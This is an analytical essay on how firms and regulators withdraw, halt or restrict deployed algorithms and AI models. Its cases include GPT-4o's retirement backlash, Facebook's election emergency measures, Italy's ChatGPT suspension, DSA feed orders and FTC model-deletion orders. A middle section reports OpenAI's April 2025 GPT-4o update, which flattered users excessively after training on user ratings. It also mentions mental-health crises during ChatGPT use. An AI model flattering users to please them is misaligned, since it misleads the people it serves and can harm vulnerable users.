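Replika is an app whose AI companions many users treat as romantic partners. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play. A case study summarised by Lai found that users experienced the change as their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company. In March, Luka restored the feature only for people who had joined before 1 February.

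That compromise limited how many more people could become attached to the feature. Luka still had to maintain it, but for a group that could only shrink as people left. In August 2025, OpenAI similarly restored GPT-4o only to paying users, though new subscribers could also get access.

Soulmate, another companion app, closed in 2023 despite its users' attachment. Lai describes a study in which some of its users grieved as if for a death, while others tried to recreate their companion on a different service. People who think of a companion as a personality they can move may therefore accept a substitute, but many GPT-4o users thought of theirs as inseparable from the model.

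Users can also force a firm to withdraw an algorithm. In July 2022 Instagram was testing a full-screen feed and recommending more posts from accounts people didn't follow. Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian shared a petition to "make Instagram Instagram again", and within days Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said it would end the test and temporarily reduce recommendations. Mosseri admitted that usage data for the new design were also poor, so the complaints were not the only reason. The rollback was easy because the full-screen feed was still a test and few people had got used to it.

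Instagram's retreat on recommendations did not last. Users had delayed the shift to recommended content, perhaps by months, but in April 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told investors that AI now recommended more than half of what people saw on Instagram.

Facebook kept News Feed despite a protest that involved a much larger share of its users. Before the feature launched in September 2006, people had to visit each friend's profile to see what was new. News Feed collected these updates on one page, and many users felt exposed. The largest protest group soon had about 700,000 members, when the site had fewer than 10 million users. Facebook responded within days by adding privacy controls.

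Joining the group against News Feed took one click, and News Feed showed people which of their friends had joined, so the group's size exaggerates how strongly most members felt. Even so, Facebook kept News Feed despite protests from more than 7% of its users, while OpenAI brought back GPT-4o within a day after a far smaller share of ChatGPT's users objected. Facebook could not satisfy everyone by running the old and new versions side by side, because each person who opted out would have left their friends with less to read.

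### How many people a protest represents

Wu collected 61,846 posts over eight months, but they came from only 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts each. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts. A firm that treated each post as a separate protester would greatly overestimate the number of protesters. It could also miss many unhappy users, since both studies covered a single hashtag on X and most people never post about the software they use.

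People can also leave without complaining. Users whom Meta moved to a chronological feed in 2020 spent a fifth less time on Facebook, a drop that a count of angry posts would not have measured. A firm should therefore track cancellations and usage as well as complaints, ideally by withdrawing the system from a random group first.

Posts are useful for finding out what people want. In 46% of the posts containing a demand, people wanted OpenAI to explain itself, respond or take responsibility, while in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. These percentages are provisional because Wu sorted the posts with a language model and is still checking its reliability. OpenAI could have met some of the demands without keeping GPT-4o running.

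Many users also objected to having no say. In Lai's sample, 16 of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed also made claims about rights or consent, compared with about 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. People who feel coerced are likely to write about consent, so the difference doesn't prove that leaving GPT-4o in the menu would have prevented the protest. But it fits with what happened after OpenAI restored the choice, when most people stopped using the old model.

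### What attachment adds to the price

If all 100,000 daily users in Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate paid $20 a month and cancelled when GPT-4o disappeared, OpenAI would lose $24 million a year. With TechRadar's figure of 800,000, it would lose $192 million. A firm with $10 billion in annual revenue could bear either loss, which would be 0.24% or 1.9% of its revenue. The loss could be higher because some subscribers pay much more than $20 and a protest can put off new customers, but many of the users would have stayed.

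The calculation would be very different for a company like Luka, whose whole business depends on users' attachment. If half its customers paid mainly for the feature it removed, it could lose half its revenue. User attachment therefore limits withdrawal most at small firms that sell a relationship with one particular system. Even these firms can withdraw the system if they are willing to end the business, as the closure of Soulmate shows.

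For most other firms, backlash makes withdrawal more expensive and can delay it. They can reduce the cost by letting people choose between the old and new systems for a while, offering a good substitute and announcing the date early. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT users notice before retiring older models, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. Anthropic let paying users keep using Claude Opus 3 after its official retirement in January 2026. It has also promised to preserve the files of every model it releases for as long as the company exists, so attached users can at least hope that a retired model will return.

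These measures all take time, so they suit a planned retirement better than an emergency. Under its API policy, OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but it can give less when safety requires it. If a popular model proved dangerous, its maker would have to withdraw it from everyone at once, including people who depended on it. On the first day, the maker might be able to offer them only a staffed helpline and a short explanation.

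## Who may stop a production system, and how fast they do

To withdraw a dangerous model in an emergency, a firm needs someone who knows about the danger and is allowed to act on it, but the people who know often lack that authority. For ordinary technical faults, large technology companies avoid this problem by letting the engineers on duty undo a change before anyone knows exactly what went wrong. A similar rule is much harder to write for a system that works as designed but harms people.

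### Undo first, diagnose later

Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter of its guide to running reliable services, describes the usual procedure. Someone notices a fault and declares an incident, which brings in the other teams needed. That person normally becomes the incident commander, who directs the response and can hand the role to someone more experienced. Others repair the fault or keep customers informed. Google adapted this structure from one firefighters established in 1968 to manage wildfires.

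The engineers try to stop the damage before they look for its cause. If the trouble began soon after a release, they can roll the release back. If it affects one region, they can send traffic elsewhere. Google calls these actions "generic mitigations" and warns that they are blunt and may cause other disruptions.

Suppose a fault is costing an online shop £50 a minute, about half its normal sales, and finding the cause will take an hour, so waiting will cost £3,000. Rolling back last night's release will cost £300 in lost improvements and engineers' time, and it will stop the losses only if the release caused the fault. The rollback is worth trying if there is more than a 10% chance that the release is the cause (300 ÷ 3,000). Knight Capital's losses grew so quickly that even a small chance of stopping them would have justified disconnecting its software.

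The latest release is not always the cause of an outage. In one incident that Google describes, European customers could not create new groups of servers for 6 hours and 40 minutes. An engineer ruled out that day's release by comparing its timing with that of the first alerts. The cause was a corrupted file in a European storage system, so a rollback would not have helped. In its review, Google criticises the service for having no generic mitigation ready.

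### Releasing in stages

Engineers can limit the damage from a bad release by giving it to a small share of users first and watching the results before expanding it. They can also program an automatic rollback, which withdraws the release if errors or another measure passes a set limit.

Such a trigger catches large faults much faster than small ones. Suppose the shop gives a new ranking to 10% of its customers, who normally place 24 orders an hour. That number varies by chance by about five from hour to hour, so the shop sets the trigger at fewer than ten orders to avoid false alarms. If the new ranking breaks the page completely, the trigger will withdraw it within an hour. If the ranking reduces orders by only 5%, the shop will need about six days of data to distinguish the fall from chance as clearly as it can distinguish a drop below ten in one hour. The trigger will not catch a ranking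 that promotes a dangerous heater if the heater sells well, because orders will not fall.

People can also restart a release after a staged rollout has caught a fault. In May 2017, a bug in the software for Google Home, a voice-controlled speaker, made the speakers fetch voice-recognition files about 50 times as often as intended. A developer on call happened to notice the extra traffic on a graph and stopped the release when it had reached 25% of users. The team then blamed a different bug, raised the limit on traffic and restarted the release. When it reached everyone, on a Saturday, half of users' requests failed. Nobody declared an incident, and the fault lasted until a manager raised the limit again on Sunday afternoon.

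The developer had the authority to stop the release and did so promptly. The mistake was restarting it before anyone had found the cause, which is also the conclusion of Google's review. A firm might therefore let one engineer stop a release but require more evidence, or a second person's agreement, to restart it.

### Formal and real authority

The person with the right to decide often leaves the decision to someone who knows more. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". A chief executive can reject any proposal from a product head. But if the chief executive knows little about the proposal, and the two mostly want the same things, approving it is safer than choosing blindly, so the product head has real authority.

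In their model, the superior learns the facts with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. The superior's favourite project is worth B to the superior, and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB on average, where α is higher the more closely their interests match. The superior can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of becoming informed. The first term covers cases in which the superior knows the facts and chooses. In the second, only the subordinate knows them, and the superior approves the recommendation.

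If the chief executive has a 10% chance of knowing enough to decide (E = 0.1) and the product head has a 90% chance (e = 0.9), the chief executive actually decides 10% of the time and the product head 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). In the other 9%, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead. Aghion and Tirole show that subordinates gain real authority when superiors are overloaded or decisions are urgent. When a superior investigates everything, subordinates expect to be overruled and put less effort into finding things out.

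The model concerns new projects, where ignorance leads to inaction. But when a system is already running, inaction leaves it on. If nobody at the shop knows that the ranking is promoting dangerous heaters, it will keep promoting them.

At the shop, the engineer on call can see that searches are failing. If a written rule allows a rollback without approval, the engineer has both formal and real authority over that fault. The product head has the sales figures and test results, and therefore most of the real authority over which ranking the shop uses. The chief executive can overrule both but mostly hears what they choose to report. An employee who reads complaints may be the first to learn about the heaters, but can only try to persuade someone else to act.

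It is easier to persuade someone with what Aghion and Tirole call "hard" information, which the other person can check, such as a sales graph. "Soft" information, such as an experienced tester's feeling that something is wrong, cannot be checked and amounts to a suggestion.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many versions and tested the best few on some users. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it each day.

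The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it was too eager to praise users and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a milder account, in which some testers said the model felt "slightly off" but did not explicitly report sycophancy (excessive flattery). In both accounts, favourable test results outweighed these concerns. OpenAI says only that "we decided" to launch, and neither account names who made the final decision.

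OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. In training, OpenAI had also added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The trial also relied on what users liked, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in it.

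OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained that the model praised them absurdly, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. They began the rollback on Monday 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable, a large job with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

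OpenAI therefore took about two days to decide on the rollback and another two to complete it. The rollback probably cost little revenue, because OpenAI had a nearly identical product ready as a replacement and its most vocal users were demanding the change.

The rollback also only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was itself too flattering. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. But the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones, and OpenAI did not want to lose those improvements.

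OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to consider blocking a launch because of a model's behaviour, even when the measurements look good. If it keeps the second promise, a tester's unease alone can stop a release. OpenAI also said it might let volunteers try some updates early. But the commercial pressure remains. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the safer model, GPT-5, was not connecting with users, and linked to goals that included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

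### Facebook's emergency measures

Before the 2020 US election, Facebook prepared 63 "break the glass" measures, temporary changes to slow the spread of harmful posts if its normal moderation could not keep up. Several halted or weakened part of a recommendation system. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021) describes some of the measures, using documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. Facebook tried to stop suggesting political groups to users, gave less prominence to posts that its software flagged as possible incitement to violence, and limited each group member to 100 invitations a day, later 30.

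Several days after the election, as false claims of fraud spread widely, Mark Zuckerberg himself approved one of the largest changes, which gave more weight to a secret score for the quality of news publishers. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that mainstream news became more prominent and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees asked to keep the change, but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, said there had never been a plan to make it permanent.

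Facebook began withdrawing many of the measures at the start of December. It reduced the news-quality change to 75% strength, then 50%, then 25%, and turned it off on 10 December. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), an internal spreadsheet showed that Facebook had rolled back up to 22 measures. A fuller list shows at least 34. Staff mistakenly turned three off too early, and the company decided not to restore them. In the same month, Facebook broke up the 300-person team that had prepared for the election and reassigned its members, as Riley (2021) reports in *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection*.

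When supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook users were reporting incitement to violence at about seven times the previous week's hourly rate, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*. Less than two hours after the first rioters broke in, Facebook had put some measures in place and was considering others. O'Sullivan, Subramaniam and Duffy, in *Not stopping 'Stop the Steal'*, describe a chart from that afternoon that labels several of them "previously rolled back". Managers approved more at emergency meetings later in the day.

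Facebook could clearly change its ranking within hours when its managers agreed to. It is less clear why they had withdrawn the measures in December. Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, replied that Facebook turned some off gradually as warning signs, such as the number of posts users reported, returned to earlier levels, and kept many until the new president took office. The measures also restricted harmless posts, a fair reason not to keep all of them permanently.

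The documents also do not prove that keeping the measures would have prevented the attack. The groups that denied the election result grew quickly even while the measures were on. Much of this growth came from a few organisers, with 0.3% of members sending 30% of the invitations.

Engagement influenced some of Facebook's decisions. In one experiment, the company trained an algorithm to demote posts that users would consider "bad for the world". This reduced objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version, which left more of the bad posts in place but did not reduce use, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never made such a change solely because of its effect on time spent. In February 2021, Facebook's growth team urgently asked for an end to all the emergency measures on groups. Tighter limits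 on invitations had reduced the number of people joining groups by 3–5%.

Evidence about the weeks before the January 6 attack points more to political caution than to concern about revenue. Just Security's *Insiders’ View of the January 6th Committee’s Social Media Investigation*, written by the committee's investigators, says they expected to find that platforms had held back to protect their profits. They found little direct evidence of this and concluded that Facebook was mainly trying not to anger the political right. A firm can therefore hesitate to restrict an algorithm even when lost revenue is not the main obstacle.

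### When there is no alarm

When a system crashes, as in Cloudflare's bot-detection outage, an alarm usually goes off and someone is responsible for fixing it. Both are often missing when the harm leaves revenue intact, which would help explain why firms are slower to act on such harm.

The cases fit this explanation only roughly. Google Home had a technical fault, but a developer noticed it by chance and nobody took charge for nearly two weeks. OpenAI had no alarm to detect flattery in its update, but angry users alerted the company, which acted within days.

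Those users noticed the problem because they found the praise ridiculous, and people who believed it had little reason to complain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though they do not attribute these to the withdrawn update. At the time, OpenAI was looking for fraud and foreign influence operations, not for signs of distress. GPT-5, which was less flattering, did not become the default until August.

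Facebook had alarms and a large team working on the problem. But its systems mostly assessed posts and groups one at a time, and an internal analysis later concluded that this had hidden a wider movement. The team could propose emergency measures but could not make the company keep them. The team's head later complained that a senior executive had refused to set up a group to study false claims about the election, on the grounds that even studying them would create an expectation of action. If that account is right, the executive understood that people can gain real authority by holding information.

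A firm acts quickly when its alarm measures the actual harm and the person who receives the alarm can order the system stopped.

### Who else could pull the cord

There is little direct evidence on who can halt AI systems in most firms. ISACA's 2026 poll, in which most respondents did not know how long a halt would take, does not show who could order one, but it suggests that information often fails to reach the top. Only 43% of respondents had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or regulators, and 27% had little or none. 38% were confident in their board's understanding of AI risks and its response to them. A board that does not understand a system will tend to approve whatever its managers recommend.

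At Toyota, the workers closest to a fault can start a halt. An assembly-line worker who sees a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches a set point. The worker does not need to persuade a manager that stopping is worthwhile.

OpenAI's testers could raise a concern, but the launch would go ahead unless somebody decided to block it. Under a rule like Toyota's, the launch would have paused until someone had investigated their concern.

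Workers in a car factory can easily check whether a bolt is loose, but employees of a social network may disagree about whether its feed is harming people. If any of 10,000 employees could stop the network's ranking system, somebody would probably do so every day, sometimes for political reasons. A firm would have to restrict who could stop the system and which parts of it they could stop.

The online shop could let anyone who handles complaints pause a new ranking for a day during its trial. If the new ranking is worth an extra £2,000 a week, a needless pause costs less than £300. Replacing the established ranking with the bestseller list for a day would cost about £8,600, so the shop might require two people to approve that.

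## Orders to suspend a service or offer an unprofiled feed

Regulators and courts can order a firm to switch a system off or to offer users an alternative. Refusing may then cost the firm more than the revenue it would lose by complying, so its response is better evidence of what it is able to do than its voluntary choices are.

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a bug in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had 20 days to say how it would address these problems, and risked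 a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without handling Italians' data, so it blocked access from the country the next day and refunded Italians who had bought a subscription that month.

In April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to publish a clearer privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users to confirm their age. It had until the autumn to introduce a proper age check. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after it left.

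OpenAI clearly had the control and the right to halt its service in Italy, and it did so within a day. The case is much weaker evidence about cost, because Italy has under 1% of the world's population and OpenAI's other customers kept paying. The model also kept running everywhere else, so OpenAI never had to restart it from nothing, as Google did with Service Control. The Garante also didn't make OpenAI delete the models it had already trained, which would have affected every country.

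### What the block cost users

The block came without warning and applied only to Italy, so economists could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Their method, difference-in-differences, would attribute a fall of 7 percentage points to the block if, for example, Italians' output fell by 10% while output elsewhere fell by 3%.

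The study found that Italians' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing the block, such as Tor, which hides a user's location. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from people who had regained access to ChatGPT.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that the halving did not hold generally, because the effect depended on experience. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old when it was blocked, and many people were probably still learning when to trust it. A block today would affect programmers who hand over whole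 tasks to AI, and it might disrupt their work far more.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during the block, Italian firms whose work was more exposed to generative AI had share returns about 9% lower than less exposed firms. That gap is surprisingly large, given that the block lasted only four weeks and many staff could still reach the chatbot. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter regulation, or other news that month may have hurt the same firms. These losses fell on OpenAI's customers and their shareholders, so OpenAI would not have counted them when it decided whether it could afford to leave.

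### Later suspensions

The Garante issued a similar order on 30 January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot had just become popular worldwide. DeepSeek had told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people who had downloaded it could often still use it. In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated with the regulator and stopped new downloads from 15 February to 28 April 2025, but existing users kept their access.

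DeepSeek also publishes the files of its main models, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. It could have closed its own chatbot completely, but like any firm that releases a model this way, it could not have stopped others from running copies.

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot built into X, because people were using it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Internet providers carried out the blocks on government orders, so the blocks are not evidence that X could switch Grok off itself. Within days X restricted the image tools that had caused the harm but kept the chatbot running. Both countries had restored access by early February.

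The largest of these halts was in the United States, where TikTok went offline on the evening of 18 January 2025, hours before a law against its Chinese ownership took effect. The halt cut off about 170 million users. Service returned the next day, after Donald Trump promised not to enforce the law. TikTok could evidently stop its service across one of its most valuable markets in an evening, but it had good reason to expect a short halt and never bore the cost of a long one.

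### The right to an unprofiled feed

A European law asks for something milder than suspension. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms in the EU, with extra duties for very large ones, which have at least 45 million monthly users there. Three of its articles matter here:

- Article 27 requires platforms to explain how their recommender systems work. Where there are several versions, users must be able to switch between them at any time, through a control that is easy to reach.
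- Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version that is not based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.
- Article 25 forbids designs that manipulate users or impair their ability to choose freely, often called dark patterns.

A platform could offer an unprofiled feed by showing everyone the same popular videos, rather than by listing posts chronologically. But Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed, so that version reached court.

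Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta because its unprofiled feed was hard to find and did not stay selected. Golunova (2025) explains in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* that Meta's apps returned to the profiled feed whenever a user closed and reopened them. Moving to another part of the app could also switch the feed back.

On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that this broke the DSA. The judge held that having to choose repeatedly wears people down, and that opening a different section of an app is not a decision to return to profiling. Within two weeks, Meta had to remember Dutch users' choice of feed and make the unprofiled option easy for them to reach on several pages where it was not. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply in full, up to €5 million.

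Meta appealed and asked for the order to be suspended until 31 January 2026. It argued that the changes affected the core of both services, had to pass privacy, security and other tests, and required Apple and Google to approve the new apps. Bits of Freedom replied that a temporary solution would be quicker. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) thought this would save little time and carry much greater risks. On 28 October it gave Meta until 31 December, partly because Meta itself had mentioned a period of three months. Bits of Freedom had wanted the change in place for the Dutch parliamentary election, but the vote took place the next day, before the change was made.

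Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, but told the court that about 4% of users would not see them until mid-March because of bugs. One working day before the appeal hearing, it withdrew all its substantive objections, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*. Its remaining objections were mostly about urgency and deadlines. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum penalty of €100 million. The court raised the maximum from €5 million to €10 million, because the lower limit gave Meta too little incentive to comply.

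A Meta spokesperson said that the company was confident it complied with the DSA and that it would challenge the ruling in full proceedings, as Sterling reports in *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*. By May, Meta had also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. If it wins there, it may be able to give Dutch users the same version as other EU users, whom the order has never covered.

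### How long the work really took

According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, Meta first told the District Court that the changes would be radical and take at least six to twelve months, rather than three. It also argued that any order should lapse after the election, which was less than a month away. Fabbri points out that together these arguments would have meant Meta never had to do anything.

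| | Weeks after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Original deadline | 2 |
| Extended deadline (31 December) | 13 |
| Changes made for about 96% of users (6 January) | 14 |
| Extension requested by Meta (31 January) | 17 |
| Changes expected for the other 4% (mid-March) | About 23 |
| Meta's first estimate | At least 26 to 52 |

Meta therefore finished most of the work in about half the shortest time it had first said it needed. For most users, it also finished more than three weeks before the date it had requested in October. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because Meta's first estimate may have covered demands by Bits of Freedom that the court rejected. But a firm fighting an order has an incentive to give a long estimate, and accepting this one would have meant waiting until April at the earliest.

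The Court of Appeal accepted in March that the two-week deadline had not been realistic, and the bugs suggest that Meta was not simply stalling. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes months of testing the apps to see whether Meta had obeyed. Two months after many users had received the new design, at least 4% still had the old one. Meta was also testing slightly different designs on different groups, which made it hard to tell a bug from an experiment or from disobedience. By August, Meta seemed to be following all the orders, though the two sides still disagreed about whether it had done so on time.

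Meta spent the three months making its apps and websites remember a user's choice of feed and display a menu. It did not have to switch off the ranked feed or build a chronological one, which Instagram had already brought back in 2022. The three months are therefore a poor guide to how fast Meta could remove ranking in an emergency. Putting every user on the existing chronological feed would require no menu or stored preferences, and Facebook's staff changed its ranking within hours on 6 January 2021. However, this would be a far worse product than the one the court ordered, and would cost Meta far more.

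### Whether refusing would have cost more

The penalties were tiny relative to Meta's revenue, which was about $200 billion in 2025, or roughly $550 million a day. At that rate, Meta takes in €100,000 in about 20 seconds and the full €10 million in about half an hour.

The loss from obeying was probably small as well. Suppose Meta earns €1 billion a year in the Netherlands, 5% of its users there switch permanently to the chronological feed, and each of them brings in 20% less. Meta would lose €10 million a year. On those invented figures, the loss from obeying would have matched the maximum penalty within a year, and refusing would have been cheaper after that.

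If the 4% of users still waiting counted as a failure to comply in full, Meta would have reached the original €5 million limit on 19 February, fifty days into the year. Further delay after that would have cost it nothing under the order. The Court of Appeal mentioned how soon Meta would reach the limit as a reason for raising it.

Meta complied anyway, so it must have had other reasons. Bits of Freedom could have gone back to court for higher penalties. The European Commission can also fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA, or about $12 billion for Meta, and openly defying a judge would have hurt Meta's position in such a case. The case therefore shows only that Meta would accept a small loss in one small country to avoid a larger legal risk, not how large a loss it would accept.

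### How many people choose the option

Neither Meta nor the European Commission has published how many people use the unprofiled feeds. The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* describes adoption in Europe as modest but gives no number. The Commission seems not to know the number. According to Fabbri, it invited bids in August 2025 for research that would cover, among other things, how often people switch to an unprofiled recommender.

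The best comparison is X, where 24% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment normally used the chronological tab, although the share among all users may be different. The share would probably be lower if the option were in a menu that didn't save users' choices, rather than in a visible tab.

Instagram's Adam Mosseri said in September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply. This is much more than the 10% fall in time spent on Instagram in Meta's 2020 experiment. Mosseri gave an upper figure, and engagement can include likes and comments as well as time. But even if the 50% is right, what Instagram loses depends on how many people switch:

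total fall = share who switch × fall per person.

If 5% of users switch to the unprofiled feed, engagement across the service falls by 2.5%. If 24% do, it falls by 12%, about as much as Netflix would lose by showing everyone a popularity list. Instagram can therefore keep its loss small by making the option hard to find, while still meeting the requirement to offer it.

YouTube faces the same complaint from EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, which accuses the platform of making its unprofiled option counter-intuitive and hard to reach. The DSA's compulsory audits may miss such problems. YouTube's auditor, the accounting firm EY, changed the settings and checked that the recommendations changed too. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) objects that this test does not assess whether ordinary users understand the control or notice its effect.

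### Defaults, prompts and curfews

Newer measures are meant to get more people to use the option. In September 2026, Australia's government announced that it would require platforms to let every user opt out of engagement-based ranking. The draft bill would also require platforms to prompt users about opting out. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Australian government moves ahead with algorithm opt-out legislation* that in November the government won the Australian Greens' support for an amended version, despite objections from the United States.

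Hutchinson expects the law to be a useful test of what algorithms do. The test would be larger than any experiment so far, and friends could switch together. But people would choose their own feeds, so those who switched would differ from those who did not. To measure the algorithms' effect, researchers would need some randomization, such as prompting a randomly chosen group of users a month before the others.

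In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its services for teenagers in a settlement with 52 US state and territorial attorneys general. It settled less than ten days into a trial in California and admitted no wrongdoing. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, Instagram users aged 13 to 17 can choose a chronological feed without recommendations from December 2026, and parents who supervise an account can make it the default. Meta gave itself about four months to make this change and had already done similar work for Dutch users.

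The same settlement limits how long teenagers can spend on Meta's apps each day and restricts their access late at night (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). For these users, the restrictions come much closer to switching the service off than an optional feed does. If a teenager would have spent 120 minutes a day on Instagram, 30 of them after the cut-off, and does not make up those 30 minutes earlier, Instagram loses a quarter of that user's time whether or not they like the ranking. Meta accepted this for a group of users in its home market, but only when the alternative was a jury's verdict.

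### A legal duty to build a stop button

The orders against OpenAI and Meta came after a system was in use, whereas the EU's AI Act requires firms to make certain systems stoppable before they sell them. Under Article 14, the maker of a "high-risk" system must design it so that its overseers can ignore or reverse its output and can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

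High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, decides whether someone can borrow, or serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Social media feeds and shop rankings are not on the list. Many of the systems that bring in the most revenue therefore fall outside Article 14, and their owners must include a stop button only if another rule requires it, though they may choose to add one as a precaution.

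Where the article does apply, it deals with two of the obstacles to practical power, the missing control and the missing entitlement. It does not require the firm to be able to cope with the consequences. Suppose a bank's software assesses 400 loan applications each morning. The bank could pass an inspection by showing that a trained employee can stop the software at once. If staff then needed 20 minutes for each application, one morning's applications would take them 133 hours, and a bank with six loan officers would have to turn most customers away.

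Firms were due to meet these requirements from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

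## Orders to delete models

Since 2019, US regulators have made some firms delete their models. Deletion is permanent, whereas a bank that stops its software can restart it the next day. These orders are called algorithmic disgorgement, after ordinary disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer gives up the profits of the wrong.

### What an order covers

Most of these orders come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. It enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices but does not mention algorithms. Its first deletion order was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data by deception. Phillips, in *Opinion of the Commission*, bases that order on the FTC's general power to stop deceptive practices and notes that an order can go beyond the original offence to prevent similar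 ones.

In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use one of its main powers to recover money that firms had made illegally. In *The Deletion Remedy* (reviewed by Margot Kaminski in Jotwell), the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that deletion orders survive this ruling, because they control what a firm does next and don't make it pay anything. Courts have had little chance to decide the point, since Cambridge Analytica did not defend itself and the firms in later cases settled.

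The orders define broadly which models must be deleted. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, a photo storage company, covers any model developed "in whole or in part" using the faces of people who used its app, so one photo would be enough. The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica covers any work product that "originated" even partly from the Facebook data, which may go further. For example, a firm could train a small model to copy the answers of a covered model without using any of the original photos. The copy clearly originated from the photos, but a lawyer could argue that the firm did not develop it "using" them.

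Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models and confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep anything that a court or government agency needed as evidence, as long as it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. The FTC could demand documents and interview staff, but the order did not require an outside expert to check the company's computers.

Cambridge Analytica had only ten days from when its order took effect to carry out the deletion, and 30 to provide a sworn statement. The case also shows that written assurances of deletion may be unreliable. After press reports in 2015, Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data. Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate and the researcher who had built the model both certified that they had. According to Phillips, other people or companies still had the data, or models based on it, when the FTC brought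 its case.

### What five firms lost

Cambridge Analytica's models were central to its business, which included profiling voters for political campaigns. About 250,000 Facebook users answered a personality questionnaire in an app, and researcher Aleksandr Kogan trained an algorithm to predict their personalities from the pages they had liked. He then used it to score their friends, who had not answered the questionnaire. The app collected data on at least 50 million of these friends. Deleting only the questionnaires would have left the algorithm able to score new people. The company had filed for bankruptcy 18 months before the deletion order, so the order put no revenue at risk.

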